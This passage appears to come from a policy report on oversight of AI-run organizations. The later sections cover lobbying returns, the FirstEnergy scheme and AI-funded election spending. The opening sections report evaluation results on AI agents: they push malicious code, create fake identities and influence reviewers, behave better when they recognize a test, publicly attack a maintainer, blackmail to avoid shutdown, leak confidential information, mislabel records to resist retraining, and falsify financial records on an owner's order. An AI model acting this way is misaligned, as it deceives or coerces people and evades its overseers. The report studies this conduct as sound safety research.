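To find out how common the behavior was, the researchers put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four models in 1% or less. Opus 4.8 also created a fake identity in 54 of its 200 runs and went on to influence a human reviewer in 11. An agent in a hacking challenge has reason to think it is supposed to attack something, so these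 rates can't be applied to an agent that runs a shop.

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also considered far more often that someone might be testing their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Models that behaved well only when they recognized a test would show the same improvement. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about how much of the change comes from better training. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain. It stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked more freely than it would on the real internet.

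### Public attacks and blackmail

In a smaller case from February 2026, outside any test, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. The maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the proposal because the task was meant for human contributors. According to the blogger DeepakNess, the agent replied about 30 minutes later with a link to an article it had published about Shambaugh's "gatekeeping behavior" and told him that his prejudice was hurting the project. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on 12 February that the agent was autonomous enough to respond to the rejection with its own blog entry.

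The article attacked Shambaugh personally, and *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. Criticizing someone who has rejected your work is lawful and often fair, however, and Shambaugh had rejected the change because of who wrote it, regardless of its quality. The case fits the worry in Dal Bó and Di Tella's model that threats may become cheap, since the agent needed only half an hour and almost no money. But it is weaker evidence of unprompted conduct than the AISI incident, because the agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people set up personal agents with broad permissions and tell them to be combative.

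A year earlier, in Anthropic's 2025 *Agentic Misalignment* experiments, models acted as agents inside simulated companies. In the best-known scenario, an agent with access to company email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Some models blackmailed him by threatening to expose the affair. Nobody had instructed them to, but the designers had planted the secret for them to find and left them few other ways to avoid the shutdown.

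Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail test, and its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0%. But Lynch and colleagues report that the rate rose to about 7% when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test. Tampering with a model's internals can have side effects, so the 7% is not a clean measure of how the model would act in a real situation. But like the AISI results, it suggests that models behave well in tests partly because they recognize them as tests.

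None of these people was a public official. No agent running a real shop, including the one at Andon Market, is known to have tried to sway an inspector or a licensing office. That is only weakly reassuring, because few such shops exist and inspectors seldom visit any shop.

### What happens to agents who object

In an ordinary company, an employee's objection stops some drift before it reaches an outside overseer. AI agents working in a team could in principle check each other in the same way. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* by giving the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model.

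Ten of the tasks asked for a consulting proposal, and the researchers based each on conduct that had led a US federal agency to take action against a company. In one, a regional bank wanted higher profits, a goal that Countrywide Financial had once pursued through discriminatory lending. The teams had managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another. The other two tasks were to write software. One program recommended news articles, and false stories drew more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

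A language model graded the proposals for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7, using principles from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Part of this gap came from refusals, which get a perfect ethics score and which single agents made more often. Without refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. Human raters judged 74 of the proposals and also scored single agents higher, with an average of 0.72 compared with 0.38 for teams on a scale from 0 to 1. In the software tasks, teams recommended more misinformation and missed more cases of sepsis than single agents.

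Teams also did better on the business goals, so an owner who looks only at business results would choose the team, even if no one wanted the worse conduct that comes with it.

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why. A manager agent split each job into narrow pieces, and an agent working only on financial projections, for example, rarely thought about who might get hurt. Agents with a broader view did raise concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to those agents. As a result, the agent who put together the final proposal heard mainly from those who had gone along. Reviewers didn't help much either, and adding more review alone did not close the gap. In one run of the news task, an agent that had written a fairly balanced ranking method approved a colleague's plan to maximize misinformation and didn't mention that the two conflicted.

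It is uncertain how far this generalizes, because the gap varied considerably between models. With Claude Opus 4.5, it fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale in the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. Claude Sonnet 4's gap was about as large as Opus 4.1's. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored poorly alone and in teams, and teams of GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. The newest of these models came out in late 2025, so teams of current models may behave differently. Changing the team's size, roles and hierarchy made little difference across 90 variations.

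The experiment is evidence about dissent inside an organization. It doesn't show influence over outside overseers, because the agents who dropped out of the correspondence were colleagues with no power to stop the project, and the graders saw the proposals only after they were finished. But an auditor who later read only the final proposal would see no sign that anyone had objected. The objections appear in the internal emails, so the records that Delaware's draft would make owners keep should include such emails.

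AI agents occasionally take an objection outside their organization. Lynch and colleagues simulated an AI company that was about to publish a misleading claim about the safety of its product. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 reported the problem to the company's leaders, who told it to drop the matter. It later tried to email outside auditors, and when the system blocked the message, it gave a hesitant employee the evidence and helped her word a question to researchers at other companies. The simulated colleagues had instructions never to suggest this. Such cases were uncommon. In nine of 260 runs across 13 models, an agent itself sent confidential information out without permission.

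The researchers count this kind of leak as a failure, since an agent that leaks whenever it is confident will sometimes be wrong. OpenAI's published rules also tell its models not to act as whistleblowers. The matter is harder for an organization without employees, because training agents never to report to outsiders makes them safer for an honest owner but also removes one of the few ways a regulator might hear about a dishonest one.

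### When the judge is also a model

An agency and a company using the same AI model might share its blind spots, and Lynch and colleagues have some evidence on a related problem. They gave AI judges records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to help maintain a system for surveilling citizens. The judges only had to label whether the model had followed its operator's instruction, and the right answer was always no.

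Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 85.6% of calls when the prompt warned that a "no" would help train such refusals out of future models, but in only 16.7% when the prompt attached that consequence to a "yes" instead. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The records were the same each time, so the judges were evidently choosing labels partly for their effects. When allowed to decline, Claude judges mostly did, but some still gave the wrong label, in up to 26.7% of calls.

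Models from other developers made far fewer errors, about 1% to 14% with the first prompt. But the researchers had picked issues that Claude models tend to care about, and the model being judged was always a Claude, so this doesn't mean the other models are better judges in general.

This isn't capture as defined here, because the model being judged did nothing to win the judge over. But a regulator who relies on a model to review conduct could get verdicts that follow the model's values instead of the agency's rules, and an organization that knew those values could present its conduct to suit them. If the reviewing model and the organization's model came from different developers, they would probably be less likely to share biases, though the reviewing model could still have others.

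### What agents do when told to

The agents described so far mostly acted without instructions to deceive or resist anyone, but an owner can also order an agent to mislead an overseer. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, a founder was closing down a startup and had paid himself $35,000 from its funds. When an investor questioned the amount left to distribute, GPT-5.5 drafted a reply that left out the payment. It then removed the payment from the company's records at the founder's request. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite board minutes to show that the board had approved the payment.

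The results varied widely by model. DeepSeek V4 tampered with records in all 20 of its runs, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 19, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The researchers had tuned the scenario against particular models, so these numbers are not a ranking. But the differences are large enough that a dishonest owner could try several models to find one that complies, which is easier than finding a bookkeeper who will.

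Lobbying is a milder kind of instructed influence, and language models were applied to it early. In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003, released in November 2022, whether bills in Congress were relevant to particular companies. The model was right in 75.1% of 485 cases, slightly better than the 70.9% it would have scored by always answering "not relevant". Its immediate predecessor scored only 52.2%.

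The model also wrote a letter to the sponsor of each relevant bill. One letter, on behalf of the drug company Alkermes, supported a bill that would let Medicare, the American public health insurance program, negotiate drug prices, which a drug company would be unlikely to want. Nay then added instructions to seek changes that would raise the company's profits and to give broader reasons for them instead of the real one. The model complied without objection. It wrote a new letter proposing that negotiators take the cost of research and marketing into account, and presented this as a matter of fair prices.

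In *Language Models Can Subtly Deceive Without Lying* (2024), Dogra and colleagues had a model draft amendments that would benefit a particular company while hiding the company's identity from a second model. The drafting model often succeeded, and did so more often when it could revise its attempts. The experiment shows that a model can hide a beneficiary in plausible legal language when researchers assign it that goal, but it did not test whether an agent running a business would choose to do so.

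There is much less evidence on real officials. In a field experiment published in 2023, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent American state legislators emails written by people and by GPT-3, an early language model, and the legislators answered the two kinds almost equally often. A reply doesn't show that a legislator's vote changed, and nobody seems to have measured whether AI-written arguments change officials' decisions. The models in these lobbying experiments are also much less capable than current ones, so the results are better evidence of how early the skill appeared than of how strong it is now.

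Nay expected companies to supervise AI lobbying less and less, because automation is cheaper and faster. He saw a possible benefit, since nonprofits and individuals could afford lobbying that only large firms can pay for today. He also warned that policy could drift away from what citizens want even if no AI system had a goal of its own, and he argued that AI should not make law. The effect of cheaper lobbying would depend partly on how much companies gain from the lobbying they already do.

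## How much companies normally lobby and what they gain

Organizations spent $5.33 billion on lobbying the US federal government in 2025, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, which compiles the official reports. Bloomberg Government also put the total at about $5.3 billion. LegiList's figure was 16% higher than in 2024, and its total for 2026 had already reached $4.33 billion with the last quarter still to come. The Lobbying Disclosure Act, which requires these reports, covers contacts with legislators and officials and the research and planning behind them, but not campaign donations or advertising.

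Most of the recent growth in lobbying spending comes from more organizations hiring lobbyists. Between 2016 and 2025, total spending rose by 62%, and the number of organizations with lobbyists rose by 51%, from 13,283 to 20,123. Average spending per organization therefore rose only about 7%, to roughly $265,000, which is a decrease after inflation. Everything-PR's *Corporate Lobbying Expenses* (2026) looked at ten Fortune 500 companies over the same years and found that their spending rose by 36%, or 1.6% after inflation. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that large companies rarely double their real spending in a year or two.

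### Few companies lobby, and those that do rarely stop

*The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2013) followed 3,260 American listed companies from 1998 to 2006. Only 10% lobbied at all during that period. A company that lobbied one year had a 92% chance of lobbying the next, and in a typical year 96% of lobbying spending came from companies that had also lobbied the year before.

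Their explanation is that starting is expensive. A company has to find lobbyists, teach them its business and work out which legislators matter. Let *π* be what lobbying would earn the company this year after running costs, *W* the future value of already having a lobbying operation, and *E* the one-time cost of setting it up. A newcomer starts only if *π* + *W* is at least *E*, but a company that lobbied last year continues as long as *π* + *W* is above zero. If *E* is $300,000 and *π* + *W* is $100,000, the newcomer stays out and the company that already lobbies continues, even though both have the same amount at stake.

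The persistence might instead reflect lasting differences between companies. A large defense contractor, for example, always has business in Washington. Kerr and colleagues used several statistical methods to try to separate these differences from the effect of having lobbied before. Having lobbied the year before raised a company's chance of lobbying by 65 percentage points in one estimate and by 44 in another, whose method tends to underestimate the effect.

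Kerr and colleagues also used a natural experiment, the sharp fall in 2004 of the cap on H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreign workers. Companies that already lobbied on other issues began to lobby on immigration too. But the change did not lead other companies to start lobbying, even those that depended heavily on the visas. In the paper's 2011 draft, the researchers add that the response of companies already lobbying depended on how much the visas mattered to their business, rather than on how much they had lobbied before.

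AI agents could plausibly reduce *E*, because much of it is the time people spend learning rules and researching legislators. If so, more small companies would start lobbying, and more would stop when an issue passed. The 92% figure would then be a poor guide to AI-run organizations. This is conjecture, and *E* also includes building trust with legislators, which may take an agent as long as it takes a person.

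### Size and regulation

The companies in the sample that lobbied had about four times the sales of those that didn't. Among those that lobbied, size was a much weaker predictor of how much they spent, with a correlation of only 0.28 between sales and lobbying spending. Median spending was $164,000 a year and the average was $475,000, because a few companies spent far more than the rest. Companies new to lobbying started at a median of $74,000 and increased to about $200,000 over the following years.

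Spending also rises when government decisions threaten a company's sales. US export rules have kept Nvidia from selling its best AI chips in China, at an estimated cost of $50 billion in sales. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Nvidia's lobbying budget rose from about $640,000 to $4.9 million. New tariffs had a similar effect across many industries in 2025. Bloomberg Government found 42% more lobbying filings on trade that year than in 2024. A Washington lobbyist quoted in its article *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* says chief executives phoned about trade themselves.

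### What AI companies report

In *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight added up the lobbying reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. The three companies spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

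POGO's percentages imply that Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI together spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. But *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) gives figures that total only $4.4 million: $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI. Double counting may explain the gap, because a company's own report is supposed to include what it paid outside lobbying firms, and those firms report the same fees again. LegiList avoids this problem by using the larger of the two figures for each organization and year. Comparisons between companies need to use the same counting method throughout, because a gap of this size could easily be mistaken for a suspicious increase.

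Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown fastest of the three. It rose from $100,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to its filings on LegiList. OpenAI's spending nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to $2.22 million, while Google's and Microsoft's stayed near their usual levels, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Meta still spends far more than the AI startups, with $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

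The increases have ordinary explanations. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models early in the year (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026), and export controls were among its main topics in the second quarter (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). The amounts are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's second-quarter lobbying spending equals about 0.01% of its reported third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026). Lobbying reports also leave out most political money. For example, AI companies and their leaders gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign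 Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

Lobbying reports don't show what a company wanted. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists more than a dozen bills, seven lobbyists, both houses of Congress, the White House and two departments. But the form has no place to state which side the company took, and POGO notes that some AI companies favor more oversight.

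People still direct all of these organizations, so none is AI-run as defined here. Their figures are mainly useful for showing how quickly lobbying can grow in a new industry without any evidence of capture.

### Why estimates of the return differ so much

The most famous estimate of the return on lobbying comes from a 2004 tax holiday, which let American companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of the normal rate of up to 35%. In *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (2009), Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz compared companies' tax savings, taken from their audited accounts, with what those companies had spent lobbying for the law. The companies saved more than $220 for each dollar spent.

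This figure counts the entire saving as a return on lobbying, which assumes the law would not have passed without it. It also comes from a successful campaign, and a fair average would include money companies spent on bills that failed. If the lobbying raised the law's chance of passing by five percentage points, the expected saving per dollar would be 5% of $220, or $11. If it raised the chance by one point, the expected saving would be $2.20, a profit of $1.20 on each dollar.

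That last figure is close to what Karam Kang found by a very different method in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016). Kang studied energy legislation in the Congress of 2007 and 2008, including proposals that failed, and built a model in which companies on both sides choose how much to spend. Lobbying had a very small effect on a proposal's chance of becoming law, but the average return was still over 130% because laws can be worth so much. For example, if a bill is worth $500 million to a company, and $400,000 of lobbying raises its chance by only 0.2 percentage points, the company gains $1 million on average, a return of 150% after subtracting the $400,000.

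Kang's estimate seems the better guide to what a company can expect, because it includes failures and opponents. Its main weakness is that nobody can observe what would have happened to a bill without the lobbying, so the estimated return depends on the model's assumptions about how companies choose their budgets.

If lobbying pays even 130%, companies should presumably do much more of it. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder examined a version of this puzzle in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003) by comparing campaign donations with the value of the policies at stake. Defense contractors, for example, gave little more than $10 million per election, while the government bought $134 billion of equipment and services from the industry in a year. They also reviewed about 40 earlier studies of votes in Congress. In three out of four cases, donations had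 no significant effect or were associated with votes against the donor's interest. They concluded that donations are mostly a way of taking part in politics, like volunteering, and rarely an investment.

Their evidence is weaker on lobbying because it mostly concerns donations, which federal law limits. Kerr and colleagues put total lobbying spending at nine times campaign contributions. Studies of votes can also miss influence on a bill's wording or on whether it reaches a vote.

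The difference between average and marginal returns explains part of the puzzle. Suppose a company's first $1 million of lobbying gets its case heard and is worth $100 million, while the second $1 million only repeats the case and is worth $1 million. The company has gained $101 million from $2 million, an average of about $50 per dollar, yet it has no reason to spend more. As Stigler pointed out, a company also has little reason to pay for a law that its competitors will win for everyone. The tax holiday, for example, was open to companies that had not lobbied for it.

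*How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby*, a paper from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, found that in the weeks around a 2007 law that tightened lobbying rules, shares fell further in companies that had lobbied more relative to their size. This suggests that investors thought lobbying was valuable. But the financial crisis was beginning at about the same time, and the controls for company characteristics may not fully remove its effect.

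These results suggest that the amount an organization spends on lobbying is a weak guide to the harm its lobbying could do. If a few hundred thousand dollars can be worth millions, an AI-run organization could gain a great deal on a normal budget. An organization that spends unusually large amounts may also be getting very little for its money.

### What a personal connection is worth

Clients pay lobbyists partly for access to particular people. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen followed lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the revenue the lobbyist brought in fell by 24%, about $182,000 a year. The lobbyist's knowledge of law and procedure had not changed, so the drop is a reasonable estimate of what the connection was worth.

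However, senators don't leave office at random. When one loses an election, the whole party may lose influence, including the lobbyist's other contacts. This is less likely to be the full explanation because the payments from clients dropped suddenly. The study also measures what clients paid, and they may have overestimated what a connection could do for them.

An AI-run organization can hire former Senate staff for the personal connections an AI agent lacks, as ordinary companies routinely do. All seven lobbyists on Anthropic's second-quarter lobbying report had held government posts, according to LegiList. If AI makes drafting and research nearly free, connections may become a larger share of what lobbying money buys, although nobody has measured this.

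### Predicting what a company should spend

An overseer can use these regularities to estimate what a company would normally spend and then look closely at any that spend far more. A simple model predicts the logarithm of this year's spending. Logarithms put companies of different sizes on one scale, since a rise from $50,000 to $100,000 counts the same as one from $5 million to $10 million. Let *S* be spending in thousands of dollars, *S*₀ last year's spending, *R* revenue in millions of dollars and *B* the number of pending bills that affect the company:

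ln *S* = *a* + 0.2 ln *R* + 0.05 *B* + 0.7 ln *S*₀

The term *a* varies by sector and year, so an event such as the 2025 tariffs raises the expected figure for every company it affects. The coefficients here are invented for illustration. A real overseer would estimate them from several years of lobbying reports.

Consider an invented AI-run trucking company, Larkfield Freight, with revenue of $2 billion. It spent $400,000 on lobbying last year, and six pending bills affect it. If *a* is 0.2 for its sector, the calculation is as follows:

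| Term | Value | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sector and year | – | 0.20 |
| Revenue | ln 2,000 = 7.60 | 1.52 |
| Pending bills | 6 | 0.30 |
| Last year's spending | ln 400 = 5.99 | 4.19 |
| Total | | 6.21 |

The predicted logarithm of 6.21 corresponds to about $500,000, but Larkfield spent $1.5 million, three times as much. The residual, the gap between the actual and predicted logarithms, is ln 3, or 1.10. If residuals for ordinary companies have a standard deviation of 0.5, Larkfield's is 2.2 standard deviations above zero, and only about one company in 70 would be that far above by chance. But that is still about 28 of every 2,000 companies that lobby, so the result only justifies reading Larkfield's reports.

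If the reports show that the overseer missed ten bills on self-driving trucks, adding them raises the expected figure to about $820,000 and reduces the residual to 1.2 standard deviations, which about one company in nine would exceed. If most of the extra money instead went to lobbying on a single bill to cut the budget of the agency that inspects Larkfield's trucks, the residual would still be 2.2. The overseer would then have a specific reason to worry, though the spending would be only one sign among several.

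The model also needs a separate step for companies that don't lobby at all, because zero has no logarithm. Kerr and colleagues' results suggest first predicting whether a company lobbies and then how much. Since companies rarely start lobbying but usually continue once they have, an overseer learns more from a company's first lobbying report than from its tenth.

### Where the prediction fails

With only a handful of AI-run companies in a sector, an overseer can't estimate how much lobbying is normal for them. The overseer would have to compare them with human-run companies, whose costs and habits differ. If the AI-run companies all ran on the same AI model and lobbied heavily, comparing them with one another would make heavy lobbying look normal.

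A threatened industry has good reason to lobby more, and counting bills only partly corrects for this, because one bill that would ban a company's product matters more than 20 that would change its paperwork. The correction can also hide the lobbying that the overseer is trying to detect. If Larkfield persuaded a friendly legislator to introduce the bill against its inspectors, that bill would increase *B*, and the model would count some of the spending on it as normal.

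Including last year's spending in the baseline causes a similar problem. If Larkfield raised its budget by 30% every year while its revenue and the number of bills stayed the same, it would go from $400,000 to almost $3.3 million in eight years. Its residual would never exceed 1.2 standard deviations, because each year's increase becomes part of the next year's baseline. Comparing the company's spending with what it spent five years earlier would catch this, but it would also flag many companies that had simply grown.

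Cheap AI labor is probably the hardest problem, because it makes spending an unreliable measure of lobbying effort. If an hour of lobbying work costs $200 from a person and $2 from an AI agent, $500,000 buys 2,500 hours from people or 250,000 from agents. An organization could multiply its contacts with officials while its reported spending fell, and its residual would be negative. It might not even have to report, because the Lobbying Disclosure Act defines a lobbyist as an individual whom a client employs or retains for pay, and an AI agent probably doesn't qualify.

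The number of contacts would be a better measure of lobbying effort than the dollars spent. But federal lobbying reports name only the agencies and houses of Congress that a company approached, not the individual meetings or messages, so an overseer would have to get that information from the officials who were contacted.

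## Political money and comments sent through other groups

Companies can pay other groups to argue for their positions, such as trade associations, charities or nonprofits they helped set up. These payments often don't appear in the companies' own lobbying reports. Officials and voters then hear from a group that seems independent, and they often can't find out who paid for its message.

### Following a payment

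Companies in the United States that send political money through another group usually use a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit named after the section of the tax code for "social welfare" organizations. A 501(c)(4) can accept unlimited corporate donations and spend some of the money on politics. It often passes money to a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend any amount on elections as long as it doesn't give to candidates or coordinate with them.

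Suppose Larkfield Freight, the invented trucking company, gave $1 million to a 501(c)(4) in January 2026. In October the nonprofit gave most of it to a super PAC, which bought ads against a member of Congress who wants stricter truck inspections. It gave the rest to a think tank for a report on what inspections cost.

| Step | Who reports it | What becomes public | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
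| Larkfield pays the nonprofit, January 2026 | The nonprofit, in its tax return | Its total income, but no donor names | As late as November 2027 |
| The nonprofit pays the super PAC, 20 October | The super PAC | The nonprofit's name and the amount | 3 December, a month after the election |
| The super PAC buys the ads, 25 October | The super PAC | The cost, the seller and the candidate | Within 24 hours |
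| The nonprofit pays the think tank, October | The nonprofit, in its tax return | The think tank's name and the amount | As late as November 2027 |
| The think tank publishes its report | Nobody | Nothing about who paid, unless it chooses to say | – |

A reporter who starts from the ad can identify the nonprofit a month after the vote, but can't trace the money any further. A trade association hides its members' money just as well, because its public tax return doesn't name them either. Federal law forbids giving in someone else's name, and a nonprofit that buys election ads itself has to name people who gave for that purpose. But both rules depend on what the donor intended, so a company that attaches no written instructions to its gift is hard to catch. Companies may not give their own money to a federal candidate's campaign, which makes ads and reports more useful to them.

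### FirstEnergy and Ohio's House Bill 6

The electricity company FirstEnergy used a chain like this to win a state law. In 2016 its power-generation business was losing hundreds of millions of dollars, much of it at the subsidiary that owned its nuclear plants. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of FirstEnergy Corp* (2024), FirstEnergy and that subsidiary paid about $60 million between 2017 and 2020 to Generation Now, a 501(c)(4) group controlled by the Ohio legislator Larry Householder. An internal presentation described such groups as the company's "preferred manner of giving" and noted that they don't have to name their donors.

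The first $1 million went directly to Generation Now. From 2018, FirstEnergy sent its own share through Partners for Progress, a second nonprofit that it alone funded and whose directors included two FirstEnergy lobbyists. For these payments, Generation Now's donor list would have shown Partners for Progress instead of FirstEnergy.

The money helped elect allies of Householder, who helped make him speaker of the Ohio House in January 2019. FirstEnergy executives then worked with him on House Bill 6, which contained a $1 billion bailout of two nuclear plants and became law that July. When opponents began collecting signatures for a referendum, FirstEnergy sent another $13 million through Partners for Progress to stop them. Prosecutors called the whole effort against the referendum a $38 million dirty-tricks campaign, according to Fortune (2024). In March 2020 the company paid $2 million toward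 a ballot initiative on term limits that could have let Householder stay on as speaker for up to 16 more years. FirstEnergy was trying to entrench a legislator who had helped it, but the initiative never reached the ballot.

In 2019, FirstEnergy also paid $4.3 million to Sam Randazzo, a lawyer and lobbyist, shortly before the governor made him chair of the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO), which regulates the company. The U.S. Attorney's Office for southern Ohio announced in *FirstEnergy charged federally, agrees to terms of deferred prosecution settlement* (2021) that the company had admitted paying this sum to a public official who then used the position to help it.

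Proving this against individuals has been harder. ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026) reports that jurors in the trial of two former executives deliberated for nine days without agreeing. One sticking point was whether Randazzo was a public official when the money arrived. A witness also testified that the executives were still pushing for someone else to get the job. Payments to Randazzo had begun in 2013, according to News From The States, and companies often hire well-connected lawyers. A payment made just before an appointment can buy the same influence as a bribe made just after it, and it is much easier to explain.

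Disclosure reports didn't expose the scheme. Part of the evidence came from Tyler Fehrman, who worked on the referendum campaign. After a lobbyist on the other side offered him money for inside information, he went to the FBI and recorded his conversations with the lobbyist. Agents arrested Householder in July 2020.

Fehrman was an outsider whose help the scheme needed. An AI-run organization would have to approach such people too, so it should still risk getting caught this way. It would also need people to sit on the boards of its nonprofits, because state laws generally require human directors. FirstEnergy's own employees were a poor safeguard, which is some evidence against the idea that a company with many employees will catch its own misconduct. The company processed two $10 million payments to Partners for Progress, and nothing in its accounts showed that its own executives partly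 controlled the recipient.

### What the scheme has cost so far

Householder is serving a 20-year sentence. FirstEnergy paid $230 million in 2021 under an agreement to defer its prosecution. It had completed the agreement's three-year term by July 2024, according to a briefing by the trade association OMA (2024), but the federal charge was to stay on file until related cases ended. In August 2024 the company agreed to pay Ohio $20 million, and the state agreed not to prosecute it, according to WYSU's *FirstEnergy agrees to $20 million payout, no prosecution by state of Ohio* (2024). The SEC order added a $100 million penalty meant for harmed investors. According to NYU Law, an extension gave the SEC's staff until March 2026 to propose how to distribute the money.

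PUCO (2025) ordered FirstEnergy's Ohio utilities to pay $250.7 million, most of it a customer refund equal to three times the $60 million. A settlement in January 2026 replaced that order. It dropped the fines and raised the refunds to $249 million, according to News 5 Cleveland. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, gives a higher figure, about $280 million, in *OCC Settlement Secures $280 million in Restitution for FirstEnergy Consumers*.

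The cases against the two executives, former chief executive Charles Jones and former chief lobbyist Michael Dowling, remain open. A grand jury indicted both again in June 2026, on a combined 22 counts. In July a federal judge dismissed the SEC's separate fraud complaint against Jones, according to Mealey's *SEC's Complaint Against Former FirstEnergy CEO Tied To Bribery Scheme Dismissed* (2026). Randazzo died while facing state and federal charges.

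With the lower refund figure, the company's penalties come to about $600 million, which is ten times what it paid Generation Now but less than the $1 billion that the bailout alone was worth. In Becker's model, a company that expected this gain and penalty would go ahead even if it knew prosecutors would catch it, as long as it could keep the money. (This treats FirstEnergy and its former subsidiary as one company and leaves out private lawsuits.) The calculation is different for people, including any official whom an AI manager pays, because they can go to prison.

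### AI money in the 2026 elections

Two networks with opposite aims spent AI-industry money on the 2026 midterms under different disclosure rules. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, is a super PAC and has to name its donors. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, counted $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Public First Action, which wants stronger safeguards, is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit and doesn't have to name its donors. Anthropic's $40 million gift to the group is public because Anthropic announced it.

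Both networks passed money to separate super PACs for each party. Leading the Future gave $20 million each to a super PAC that courts Democratic voters and one that courts Republicans. One of its ads praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Donald Trump's MAGA movement, and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action's super PACs did much the same, and none of the ads Koltai describes mentions AI.

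Public First Action gave its three super PACs $24.3 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated its money could not go to elections. Outsiders can't check this, and even a restricted gift can free up other money for elections by covering rent and salaries. Leading the Future isn't fully transparent either. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's findings, it routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

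AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. (Sledge gives a slightly lower total for the race, $21.3 million.) Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. In November Leading the Future lost its biggest bet on a competitive race, $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

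Altman may be right about the races, but Sledge traces the strategy to a cryptocurrency super PAC that built up a huge fund to punish candidates who opposed its preferred rules. If the strategy has an effect, it would mainly be on legislators who drop a bill before they become targets, and election results can't show that. Dal Bó and Di Tella's threats are hard to observe for the same reason, since a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out. People run all these companies and committees, so the figures are not direct evidence of what an AI-run organization would do with a political budget.

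### Charity that follows politics

Corporate foundations have to list their grants in public tax returns, which makes them easier to study than 501(c)(4)s. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues used grants from large American companies' foundations to test whether corporate charity follows political interests. When a member of Congress joined a committee that mattered to a company, its foundation gave more to charities in that member's district. When a member left Congress, giving to the district fell for a while. Donations from companies' political committees, which are openly political, followed the same pattern. Charities with personal ties to a member, such as having the member on their board, also received more. The researchers estimate that 6.3% of corporate giving may be politically motivated, about two and a half times what companies' political committees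 donate.

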